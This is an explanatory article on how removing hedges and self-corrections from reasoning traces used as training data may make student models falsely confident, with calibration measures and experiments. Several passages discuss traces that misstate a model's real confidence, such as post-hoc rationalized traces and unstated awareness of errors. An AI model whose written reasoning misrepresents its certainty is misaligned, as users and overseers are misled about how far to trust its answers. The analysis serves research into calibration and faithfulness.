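# Removing doubt and self-correction from reasoning traces used as training data, and the risk of false confidence

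## Reasoning traces, training on them, and how overconfidence is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Since about 2024, developers have released models that write out a long passage of working before they answer. In this passage, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check a result and start again.

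Traces are also used as training data. A developer can have an existing model, the teacher, write solutions to many problems, and then train another model, the student, to reproduce them. Raw traces are long and untidy. They contain hedges ("maybe", "I am not sure"), unsuccessful explorations of alternatives, and self-corrections, in which the teacher finds and fixes a mistake in its earlier steps. Developers often cut or rewrite such passages before training, mainly to make the data shorter and more readable. Trace editing covers any selection, rewriting, deletion or prompting that changes which reasoning text ends up in the training set.

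### How a model learns to write a trace

Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, gave it a short template with one place for reasoning and another for the answer, and had it attempt each problem 16 times. A rule then scored every attempt: 1 if the final answer matched the reference, 0 if not, plus a reward for keeping to the format. With $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, the weight on that attempt in training is

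$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the format, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and the others less probable. The weight applies to the whole attempt, including any hedges. The reward has no term for the content of the reasoning. Even so, during training the traces grew longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a model presumably expresses doubt in its traces because doubt tended to accompany right answers, or at least did not prevent them.

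Supervised fine-tuning works from finished text. The developer supplies a question $x$ together with a written trace and answer, whose tokens are $y_1$ to $y_T$, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the supplied token after seeing the question and all earlier tokens of the text. A token that already had a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum; one that had 5% adds 3.0. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a modified version of this training, describes the standard one as "uniform token-level imitation". When the text comes from a teacher model, fine-tuning becomes a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another. DeepSeek distilled R1 this way. It assembled about 800,000 examples,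 some 600,000 of them reasoning samples with correct answers only, and fine-tuned smaller models on the set.

The sum runs over the trace as well as the answer, so every token of the trace is a target. The average mathematics example in DeepSeek's set is about 6,100 tokens long, and only a handful of those are the final answer. One published sample opens with "Alright" and later includes "Hmm" and "Wait a second". The student is trained to predict these words in the same way as the algebra between them, so it learns its tone from the data as well as its method. Developers sometimes leave parts of a conversation out of the loss, but they usually have to include the trace for the student to reason at all. For the reasoning variant of the model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss covers only the last turn, including its trace.

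Deleting a word from a trace therefore removes an example of it and also makes the student less likely to use it at that point. Suppose a sentence in the trace begins "Maybe the triangle is isosceles", and the student gives "Maybe" a probability of 5% there. Training on the sentence raises that probability. If an editor has cut the hedge, the target at the same position becomes "The". Since the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, raising the probability of "The" lowers the others, including that of "Maybe".

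*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a minority of high-loss tokens supplies most of the training signal, while routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5", supply little. The high-loss tokens include the words that mark a transition in the reasoning. An editor who cuts these transitions from a trace may therefore remove a good part of what the student model would have learned from it, even if the cuts remove few tokens.

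A written trace also leaves out some of what the teacher computed. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes fine-tuning as distillation with sampled tokens, in which the student sees the token the teacher wrote but not the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. Within a single trace, a step to which the teacher gave 55% probability looks the same as one to which it gave 99%, unless the wording marks the difference. The student also learns by continuing text the teacher wrote, whereas in use it continues its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that after the student takes a wrong step, the teacher's original solution no longer describes how to continue.

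### Three meanings of "confidence"

Calling a model overconfident can refer to any of three things. One is how much doubt its reasoning trace expresses. Researchers often measure this roughly, by counting words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". These counts reflect more than style. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports more such words on hard competition problems than on easier ones and, among distilled models, more from the smaller ones. But the wording also depends partly on developers' choices. DeepSeek had annotators, and then a model, rewrite early traces in a first-person conversational style, and warned that the style might win unwarranted trust from users.

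Stated confidence is the probability or phrase a model gives with its answer when prompted for one. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose among ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The form of the request strongly affects how much overconfidence is measured. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model given scenarios that called for uncertainty expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number.

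Internal confidence is the confidence an observer can measure in a model without relying on what the model writes about itself. The observer can look at token probabilities, sample the same step several times and count how often the results agree, or train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a forecasting model and obtained probabilities much closer to its real success rate than the ones it stated. These methods can give different results, though. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared each with how decisive the traces sounded, and the rank correlation across traces was 0.63 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.10 for one based on resampling.

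Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call signals of these kinds "not interchangeable". The fine-tuning loss is one reason to expect this. It adjusts the probability of particular words in particular places, but no term in it ties the word "maybe" to the chance that the answer is wrong. A student model can therefore start or stop using the word without its other signals changing.

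Fine-tuning on reasoning traces can change how confident a model sounds without a matching change in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which are full of hesitation. A judge model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. On a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while a confidence measure based on its hidden states rose from 0.911 to 0.925. A second internal measure, based on token probabilities, fell much less than the decisiveness score, from 0.909 to 0.822. For the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, both internal measures rose as the language grew more hesitant. Gani and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with a distilled model built on the same base, and the distilled model sounded surer but had lower token-level confidence. Neither comparison involved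 edited traces, so the results show that wording and internal confidence can change differently, but not how deleting doubt affects either one.

Stated confidence can diverge from correctness because it may partly reflect a model's readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. In 15 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a benchmark, the rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities are both "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation", which would explain why the two overlap but don't match.

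The trace, the answer and the stated confidence are still not independent. The model produces its answer and stated confidence from text that includes the trace, so a change in the trace can affect both. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Measuring overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right: of the answers it gives at 70%, about 70% should be correct. Overconfidence, or false confidence, is confidence higher than accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

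$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If ten answers all have 90% confidence and six are right, the only occupied bin has an accuracy of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, so the ECE is 0.30. The absolute value removes the sign of the error, so an evaluator has to look at the individual bins to tell overconfidence from underconfidence. The result also depends on where the evaluator draws the bin boundaries.

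A larger limitation of ECE is that it doesn't measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. If the model had put 60% confidence on all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the four wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling answers apart. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

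The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a confident error raises the score the most. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, compared with 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence.

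Suppose the model instead gives 95% confidence to its six right answers and 85% to its four wrong ones. Its average confidence is 91% but its accuracy is 60%, so it is badly overconfident. The bin at 95% contributes 0.6 × 0.05 and the bin at 85% contributes 0.4 × 0.85, so the ECE is 0.37, which is worse than in the original case. Yet the model discriminates perfectly, and a user who accepted only answers above 90% would never accept a wrong one.

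| Ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the right ones, 85% on the wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Real models show a milder form of the pattern in the last row. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, on AIME problems. The model got 23.0% of them right and had a very large ECE of 0.570, but its AUROC was still 0.798.

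A study that reports only ECE cannot show whether trace editing raised all confidence scores equally or erased the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. If editing added the same amount to every score, AUROC would not change, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note of any uniform inflation, and a developer could correct much of the overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the scores. If editing instead raised confidence to 95% for right and wrong answers alike, no rescaling could recover the lost ranking.

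All three measures compare confidence with correctness. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a trace reflects the process behind the answer and the uncertainty in that process. A trace is less faithful when its wording is more or less certain than the model's internal confidence, or when the model reaches the answer by a shortcut that bypasses the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this second failure.

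A student trained on traces without their hedges, abandoned approaches and corrections may become overconfident, recover less well from its own errors, or write reasoning that no longer reflects its actual confidence. It may also reason better if most of what the editor cut was clutter.

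## How doubt is removed from training traces

Curated reasoning data is common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models after their initial pretraining, describes many developers as starting from traces "heavily filtered and polished from existing models". The editing operations differ in how much they change and in what the editor knows, and an invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the teacher writes:

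> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Maybe I can add the multiples of each. Alternatively, I could list them all, but that would take too long. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the total is 53. Wait, that counts 15, 30 and the other multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of those, so the total is 53 − 6 = 47. Let me double-check the 6: 15 × 6 = 90, and 15 × 7 = 105 is too big. The answer is 47.

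"Maybe" is a hedge, and it happens to mark the step that fails. The idea of listing the numbers is an exploration of an alternative method. The passage beginning "Wait" is a self-correction, and the check near the end confirms a number that was already correct.

### Selecting whole traces

The simplest method is to keep or discard whole traces without editing them. The teacher attempts each question several times, and the developer discards the attempts whose final answers don't match a reference. This requires knowing the correct answer, but nobody has to read the reasoning. The developer would keep the example trace unchanged, including its temporary total of 53, but would have discarded it if the teacher had stopped there.

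Keeping only traces with correct answers can unintentionally remove a lot of doubt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think How to Think*, counted the passages containing "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But" in the output of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, right answers averaged 14.9 such passages and wrong answers averaged 96.5. The average over all answers was 27.0, so keeping only the right ones would cut the average by 45%. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, it would cut the average from 10.3 to 4.8.

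Part of this difference comes from repetitive text that is no loss to the training data. On MATH, 59.5% of the wrong answers ended in a loop, repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, compared with 1.9% of the right ones. Another part probably comes from difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce both more doubt and more wrong answers. To that extent, selecting for correct answers leaves fewer of the problems on which doubt was most appropriate.

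Other filters can also remove doubt as a side effect. Alibaba removed wrong answers, heavy repetition and responses that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning" from the first reasoning data for its Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes much the same filter for a later model that also processes images. The filter targets thin reasoning rather than hedging, but it would probably also remove a trace in which the teacher model states that it cannot finish the derivation and then guesses correctly. The student model would therefore see few examples of guesses that are labeled as guesses.

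Length limits can also filter out doubt. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) discards every response longer than the student model can train on at once. Traces with a lot of reconsideration tend to be long, so this rule probably removes a larger share of them than of direct traces.

### Deleting words and passages

Pattern-based deletion needs only the text and a list of strings to remove, and developers already use it for material other than doubt. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2026) lists 17 studies that clean their fine-tuning data, typically by removing stock openings such as "Certainly! Here's a revised". Even these openings carry training signal. In mathematics data, the word "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.6, compared with 2.07 for all tokens.

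The same procedure could remove doubt markers. If a script deletes only the word "Maybe" from the example, the second sentence becomes:

> I can add the multiples of each.

This cut removes only tone, since every calculation is still there. But the sentence is now a flat statement of something false, where the original was tentative. If the script instead deletes each sentence that opens with "Maybe", "Alternatively" or "Wait", it removes reasoning steps as well:

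> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the total is 53. There are 6 of those, so the total is 53 − 6 = 47. Let me double-check the 6: 15 × 6 = 90, and 15 × 7 = 105 is too big. The answer is 47.

The answer is still right, but the reason for subtracting 6 is gone. A word list also misses some doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* uses nine markers. The most frequent in passages of expressed doubt were "wait" (73.0%) and "maybe" (32.9%). When the researchers blocked all nine during generation, the models sometimes expressed their doubt in other words.

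Liu and colleagues gave the decision to a language model instead. Their prompt asks GPT-4 to look for passages with openings such as "wait" and "alternatively", and to replace them only if they confirm earlier steps or add no meaningful progress. The replacement is a fixed sentence: "Everything seems ok, let's move on." A second prompt does the same for self-checks that find no error. Neither prompt includes the correct answer. Applied to the example, they would presumably give:

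> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Maybe I can add the multiples of each. Everything seems ok, let's move on. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the total is 53. Wait, that counts 15, 30 and the other multiples of 15 twice. There are 6 of those, so the total is 53 − 6 = 47. Everything seems ok, let's move on. The answer is 47.

The edit keeps the self-correction because the mistake was real. It removes an unused option and a check, but no step that the answer depends on. It also adds assurances that the teacher never wrote, the first directly after the plan that is about to fail. The prompt's worked example has a similar problem, where the inserted sentence follows the statement that there are 2 ordered pairs, but the text then concludes that the answer should be 5.

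In the final training data, Liu and colleagues also cut everything after the inserted sentence. To choose where to cut, they had DeepSeek-R1 find the earliest point where the text was enough to reach the correct answer. The prompt for this step included that answer. They edited only some of the harder examples this way and left others at full length.

### Rewriting by a second model

A rewriter takes in a whole trace and produces a new one, so it can change tone and content at the same time. Its instructions determine what it removes.

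*DeepSeek-R1* describes rewriting traces to make them more readable. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a small set of "cold-start" traces. The developers collected thousands of problems, sampled several attempts at each from the earlier model R1-Zero, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. They then had the traces rewritten in a conversational style, with people checking the versions a model wrote. The motive was "primarily product-driven", because R1-Zero mixed languages and users tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging.

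DeepSeek preferred traces that included "reflection and verification" and did not aim to remove doubt. Words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" remained in the finished data. The developers used model answers without any doubt only for trivial sums such as 5 + 4, where the reasoning simply adds the numbers. They also conceded that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that human preferences would limit.

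The cleaner in *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has an even narrower task. The paper builds training traces for commercial models whose providers hide the reasoning. One model writes a trace, and a second one, the cleaner, receives the question and that trace. Its prompt tells it to remove classroom dialogue, comments about the task and lines that announce the answer, and forbids it to add mathematics. The list of removals doesn't include hedges, so from the example the cleaner would delete only "The answer is 47", which the pipeline later adds back in a standard form. If the cleaned version is much too short, the pipeline uses the uncleaned trace.

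ConMax is a compressor, and its purpose is to make traces shorter. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, trained a model to take a question $x$ and a full trace and write a shorter trace $\hat{z}$. They used only traces that reached the correct answer $y$. The compressor learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R(\hat{z}) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\log p_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, \hat{z}) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|\hat{z}|}\sum_{j}\log p_\phi(\hat{z}_j \mid \hat{z}_{<j}, x)$$

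where $p_\phi$ is the probability given by a separate reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. The first term is higher when the short trace makes the correct answer more probable. The second is higher when the short trace reads like something the fixed model would write itself. In the main experiments, the weight $\beta$ was 1.2.

The compressor's prompt asks it to keep corrections and explorations of other methods, but the reward has no separate term for either. Suppose that deleting a hedge raises the probability of a one-token answer from 90% to 95%. The first term then rises by 0.05, whether or not the hedge was justified. The second term may pull the other way, because the fixed model is a reasoning model that often writes "wait" itself. A compressed version of the example could read:

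> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Adding them counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The answer is 47.

The edited trace keeps all the mathematics needed for the answer, including the point about double counting. But it omits the wrong total and the demonstration of how to find and correct it. The edit therefore changes more than the tone, though a reader who checked only the mathematics would find nothing missing.

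### Generating traces without doubt

A developer can also have the teacher write traces without doubt from the start, so that nothing needs to be cut. In an experiment in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, the researchers added one instruction to each problem: "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps." They collected 800 problems that a model still answered correctly under this instruction, then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting traces. The model wrote each trace without seeing the correct answer, which the researchers used only afterwards to select the traces.

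On the example question, the teacher might now write the compressed version above. It might also write "33 + 20 = 53" and stop, and the selection would then drop the trace. The researchers say their training traces differ from the model's natural ones only in lacking expressed doubt. That claim may be too strong, because the instruction can also suppress checks and alternatives, and the 800 problems are ones the model could solve without them.

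The last operation is to generate the trace with the answer in view. RECAST does this in the step before the cleaner. Wang and colleagues give a model, the decoder, the question and the commercial model's complete answer, and ask for a first-person account of how "I" solved the problem. That answer can be wrong, though the pipeline later removes traces whose answer disagrees with a reference. For the example, the decoder might produce:

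> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. I considered listing them, but counting multiples is faster. It would be easy to count the multiples of 15 twice, because they belong to both groups. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of 15, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. I checked that 15 × 6 = 90 is the last multiple of 15 in the range.

This trace mentions an abandoned approach because the prompt calls for the approaches considered and the reasons for dropping them. If the output is shorter than the original answer, the pipeline also prompts for omitted alternatives and verification steps. But the decoder already had the solution, so these passages don't record an actual search. Wang and colleagues warn that such traces may be rationalizations after the fact and "may be overconfident". Giving a teacher model the answer can change its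 tone even without an instruction to sound confident.

### Why curators cut

The most common reason for removing doubt from traces is to reduce computation. A model runs once for every token it writes, and a student model trained on long traces writes long ones. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a class of 50 pupils grows by 20%. The original distilled model used 637 tokens to reach the answer, 60, and the model trained on their edited data used 132. Hu and colleagues compressed the training traces and cut the average response of a 7-billion-parameter student model from 8,603 tokens to 4,906.

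Many of the removed tokens repeat work that was already right. In the problem about the class, the original model found the answer, wrote "Wait, let me double-check", multiplied 50 by 1.20 and got 60 again. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* suggests that this is typical. In LIMO-v2, a public set of 800 training traces, "wait" appears an average of 77 times per trace. In the same study, GPT-5 judged the corrections that four reasoning models began without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had actually gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The other checks still have some value, because a model can't predict which check will find a mistake.

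Readability matters most when users see the trace, as in DeepSeek's case. It also matters to developers who inspect their own data.

The remaining reason is that self-corrections contain errors. A student trained on the original example learns to write "so the total is 53" as well as the correction that follows. Selecting traces by their final answer doesn't prevent this, because the error occurs in a trace that ends correctly. Rewriting the trace can remove the error, but it also removes an example of recovery. Deleting only the sentence that begins with "Wait" is worse than either, because it leaves the wrong total in the training data without the explanation of what was wrong with it.

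## What expressed doubt does inside a reasoning trace

If expressed doubt helps a model find its mistakes, a student model trained on traces without it loses a way to recover from them. Doubt may instead only accompany mistakes, in which case the student may solve problems just as well without it, but anyone reading its traces loses a warning sign. There is evidence for both views, and researchers disagree partly because they measure different things.

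### Errors that leave no visible sign

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two Korean universities, makes the most detailed case that doubt is useful. It starts from a weakness of step-by-step reasoning that Kim and colleagues call silent divergence, in which each step follows smoothly from the last while the trace moves away from the right answer. In the counting example above, the sum 33 + 20 = 53 is correct and nothing earlier in the text contradicts it, but 53 is the wrong answer.

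They distinguish two kinds of self-correction. Reactive correction follows a visible error, such as a negative angle or a value that breaks a condition in the problem. In proactive correction, the model questions an earlier step even though no such error has appeared. The "Wait" in the counting example is presumably proactive. Silent divergence produces no visible error, so on this account only proactive correction can catch it.

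To count the two kinds, the researchers sampled 4,800 solutions to mathematics problems from each of six standard models and added solutions from four reasoning models. They used GPT-5 to find the traces in which a model made an error, corrected it and reached the right answer, and then to classify what had triggered the correction.

| Model | Reactive | Proactive | Proactive share |
|---|---|---|---|
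| Six standard models together | 108 | 16 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 475 | 256 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 471 | 209 | 31% |

The main difference between the standard and reasoning models is that reasoning models correct themselves far more often, both proactively and reactively. Both kinds of correction are nearly absent from the standard models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 9 of 44 corrections (20%) were proactive, a share close to the low end for reasoning models. The counts leave out every doubt that led nowhere or spoiled a correct result, because GPT-5 selected only traces that ended well.

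There is weaker evidence that models usually fail through silent divergence. GPT-5 found "reasoning collapse" in 58.4% of 9,644 wrong answers from five standard models. But its instructions defined collapse as repetition, a change of topic, incoherence, an endless loop or invented facts, and a reader can see most of these. In one printed trace, Qwen3-8B-Base assumes that a box is a cube, finds that the volume would be 27 when the problem requires 23, and writes that this is impossible. It still fails, restating the same identity over and over, and is still doing so at step 245.

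### Adding and blocking doubt during generation

Kim and colleagues also tested whether doubt causes recovery, which counts can't show, by inserting doubt into wrong attempts. They collected every wrong attempt by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three sets of competition problems and cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length. The model then continued four times from the cut, either directly or after a short sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" The direct continuation is a control, since a fresh try sometimes succeeds by luck.

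The inserted sentence led to the right answer in about 15% of the failed attempts, although it didn't point to any error. The control did worse, and its recovery rate fell to nearly zero when the attempts were cut off at 90%. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked about as well as sentences that introduced a check, even though it doesn't mention checking.

The 15% includes attempts that would have recovered without the cue, so the gain over the control is smaller. All the inserted sentences expressed doubt or announced a check. The experiment didn't test neutral sentences, which might also have helped late in a trace by keeping the model working when it was about to finish. It also used only wrong attempts, so it couldn't measure how often doubt leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

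d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested right and wrong attempts alike. They had small models attempt each problem, then attempt it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Luck doesn't explain this, because resampling every attempt would leave the average where it was. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, so the models lost almost one correct answer for every two they gained. On cryptic crosswords the gain was only 0.45 points.

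Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse test, blocking nine doubt markers while two distilled DeepSeek models (14 and 32 billion parameters) solved problems. Performance dropped by around 10%. The drop may understate the value of doubt, since the models sometimes got around the block. It may also overstate it, because the blocked words include ordinary ones such as "check" and "might", and blocking those could hurt a model regardless of what they express.

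Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) included a control for that problem in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They blocked a longer list of words in two smaller models from the same distilled family and measured accuracy on two general reasoning and two mathematical benchmarks.

| First-attempt accuracy (%) | 1.5B, normal | 1.5B, blocked | 7B, normal | 7B, blocked |
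|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (general) | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Accuracy rose on the general benchmarks and fell in three of the four mathematical comparisons. In all eight comparisons, blocking the chosen words gave higher accuracy than blocking random words or equally frequent words, so the chosen words seem more dispensable than most.

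However, Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 21.6% on AIME 2024 with nothing blocked, while Kim and colleagues report 50% for the same model. The limit probably cut off many attempts, which favors anything that shortens a trace. The list of blocked words also includes "I", "we" and "Let", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. The models could still verify their work without the markers, which suggests that checking matters more than the words used to introduce it.

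### A bound on how long recovery takes

Kim and colleagues offer a proof that even occasional doubt is enough. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the model's distribution over possible answers after step $t$, where a step is one token. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Eight equally likely answers give 3 bits, and complete certainty gives 0. Suppose that while the entropy is above a threshold $\eta$, the model expresses doubt at each step with a probability of at least $\rho$, and that each expression of doubt lowers the entropy by at least $\delta$. The expected number of steps until the entropy reaches the threshold is then bounded by

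$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_\eta] \le \frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

Take a starting entropy of 3 bits, a threshold of 0.5 bits and a reduction of 0.25 bits per doubt. Getting from 3 to 0.5 takes at most ten expressions of doubt. If the model expresses doubt at one step in ten, that takes at most 100 steps on average, and at one step in a hundred it takes at most 1,000. (The published proof has one inequality the wrong way round. The repair is to round $(H_0-\eta)/\delta$ up to a whole number, which makes no difference here.)

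The assumption that doubt lowers entropy already contains most of this conclusion. If every "Hmm" removes a quarter of a bit, enough of them will remove any amount. The proof doesn't depend on the tokens expressing doubt, so it would work equally well for "therefore" if that word had the same effect. It also assumes that entropy never rises between doubts, although a model should often become less certain for a while after it generates a new alternative.

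There is little direct evidence for the assumption. Besides the injection test, the researchers measured how strongly a model's hidden states depended on the right answer while it worked on one AIME problem. The dependence stayed high in a model fine-tuned on traces full of doubt, which solved the problem, and fell to nearly zero in its base model, which didn't. But the difference could have arisen because the fine-tuned model was on the right track, not because it expressed doubt.

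The bound only limits how long recovery takes when doubt is present, so it doesn't show that a model without doubt must fail, either. The claim that doubt is necessary rests on a separate assumption that, once a trace has gone wrong, ordinary steps add information about the answer only if an error becomes visible. That assumption rules out a plain check that exposes a hidden mistake. In the counting example, the teacher could have tested the method without hedging on the numbers up to 15, where it gives 5 + 3 = 8 and a direct count gives 7.

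Calling the gain informational is also a problem. Kim and colleagues describe a model's internal assessment of its own reasoning as "informationally inert" until the model writes it down. But the model computes its internal states from the tokens already in the trace, so given those tokens, neither the states nor a word generated from them adds information about the answer in the technical sense. Later steps can also use the internal states without the model writing anything down, because a transformer can draw on its earlier activations through attention.

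Writing "wait" can still help by changing the computation that follows. It makes the model more likely to check its work and gives it more tokens to do so. On this reading, any text that prompts the same check would help as much. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theory closer to this one, in which reflection helps by locating the earliest wrong step. If that theory is correct, the useful part of "Wait, that counts 15, 30 and the other multiples of 15 twice" is everything after "Wait". In a small test described in the paper, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to find a single planted error in arithmetic chains and equations, and it named exactly the right step in a fair share of cases.

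Models' hidden states contain signs of error that the models don't write down. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B. Using only the first reasoning step, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the text. The traces contained almost no hedges, and the model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

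This supports the idea of an unspoken assessment, but prompting the model to act on it didn't help. Asking for a revision of every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and asking only when the answer was known to be wrong raised it by one. That one-point gain means the model recovered about 3% of failures, far below the 15% in the injection test. Timing may explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues interrupted their models before they finished, while Yuan and colleagues asked for revisions of finished solutions. The models and prompts also differed.

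Finally, low entropy doesn't mean the answer is right. A model that gives 99% to the wrong answer 53 and 1% to 47 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, well below the threshold in the example above. Kim and colleagues show that uncertainty about the next token falls at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. Their proof is therefore about how quickly a model settles on an answer, and we would need a further assumption to conclude anything about which answer it settles on.

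### Whether doubt marks an error

Even if doubt doesn't help the model, it could still help a reader find errors. Only 24.4% of proactive doubts came when the reasoning had gone wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning was wrong where the model expressed no doubt, so doubt could be a much better guide to errors than chance, or no better.

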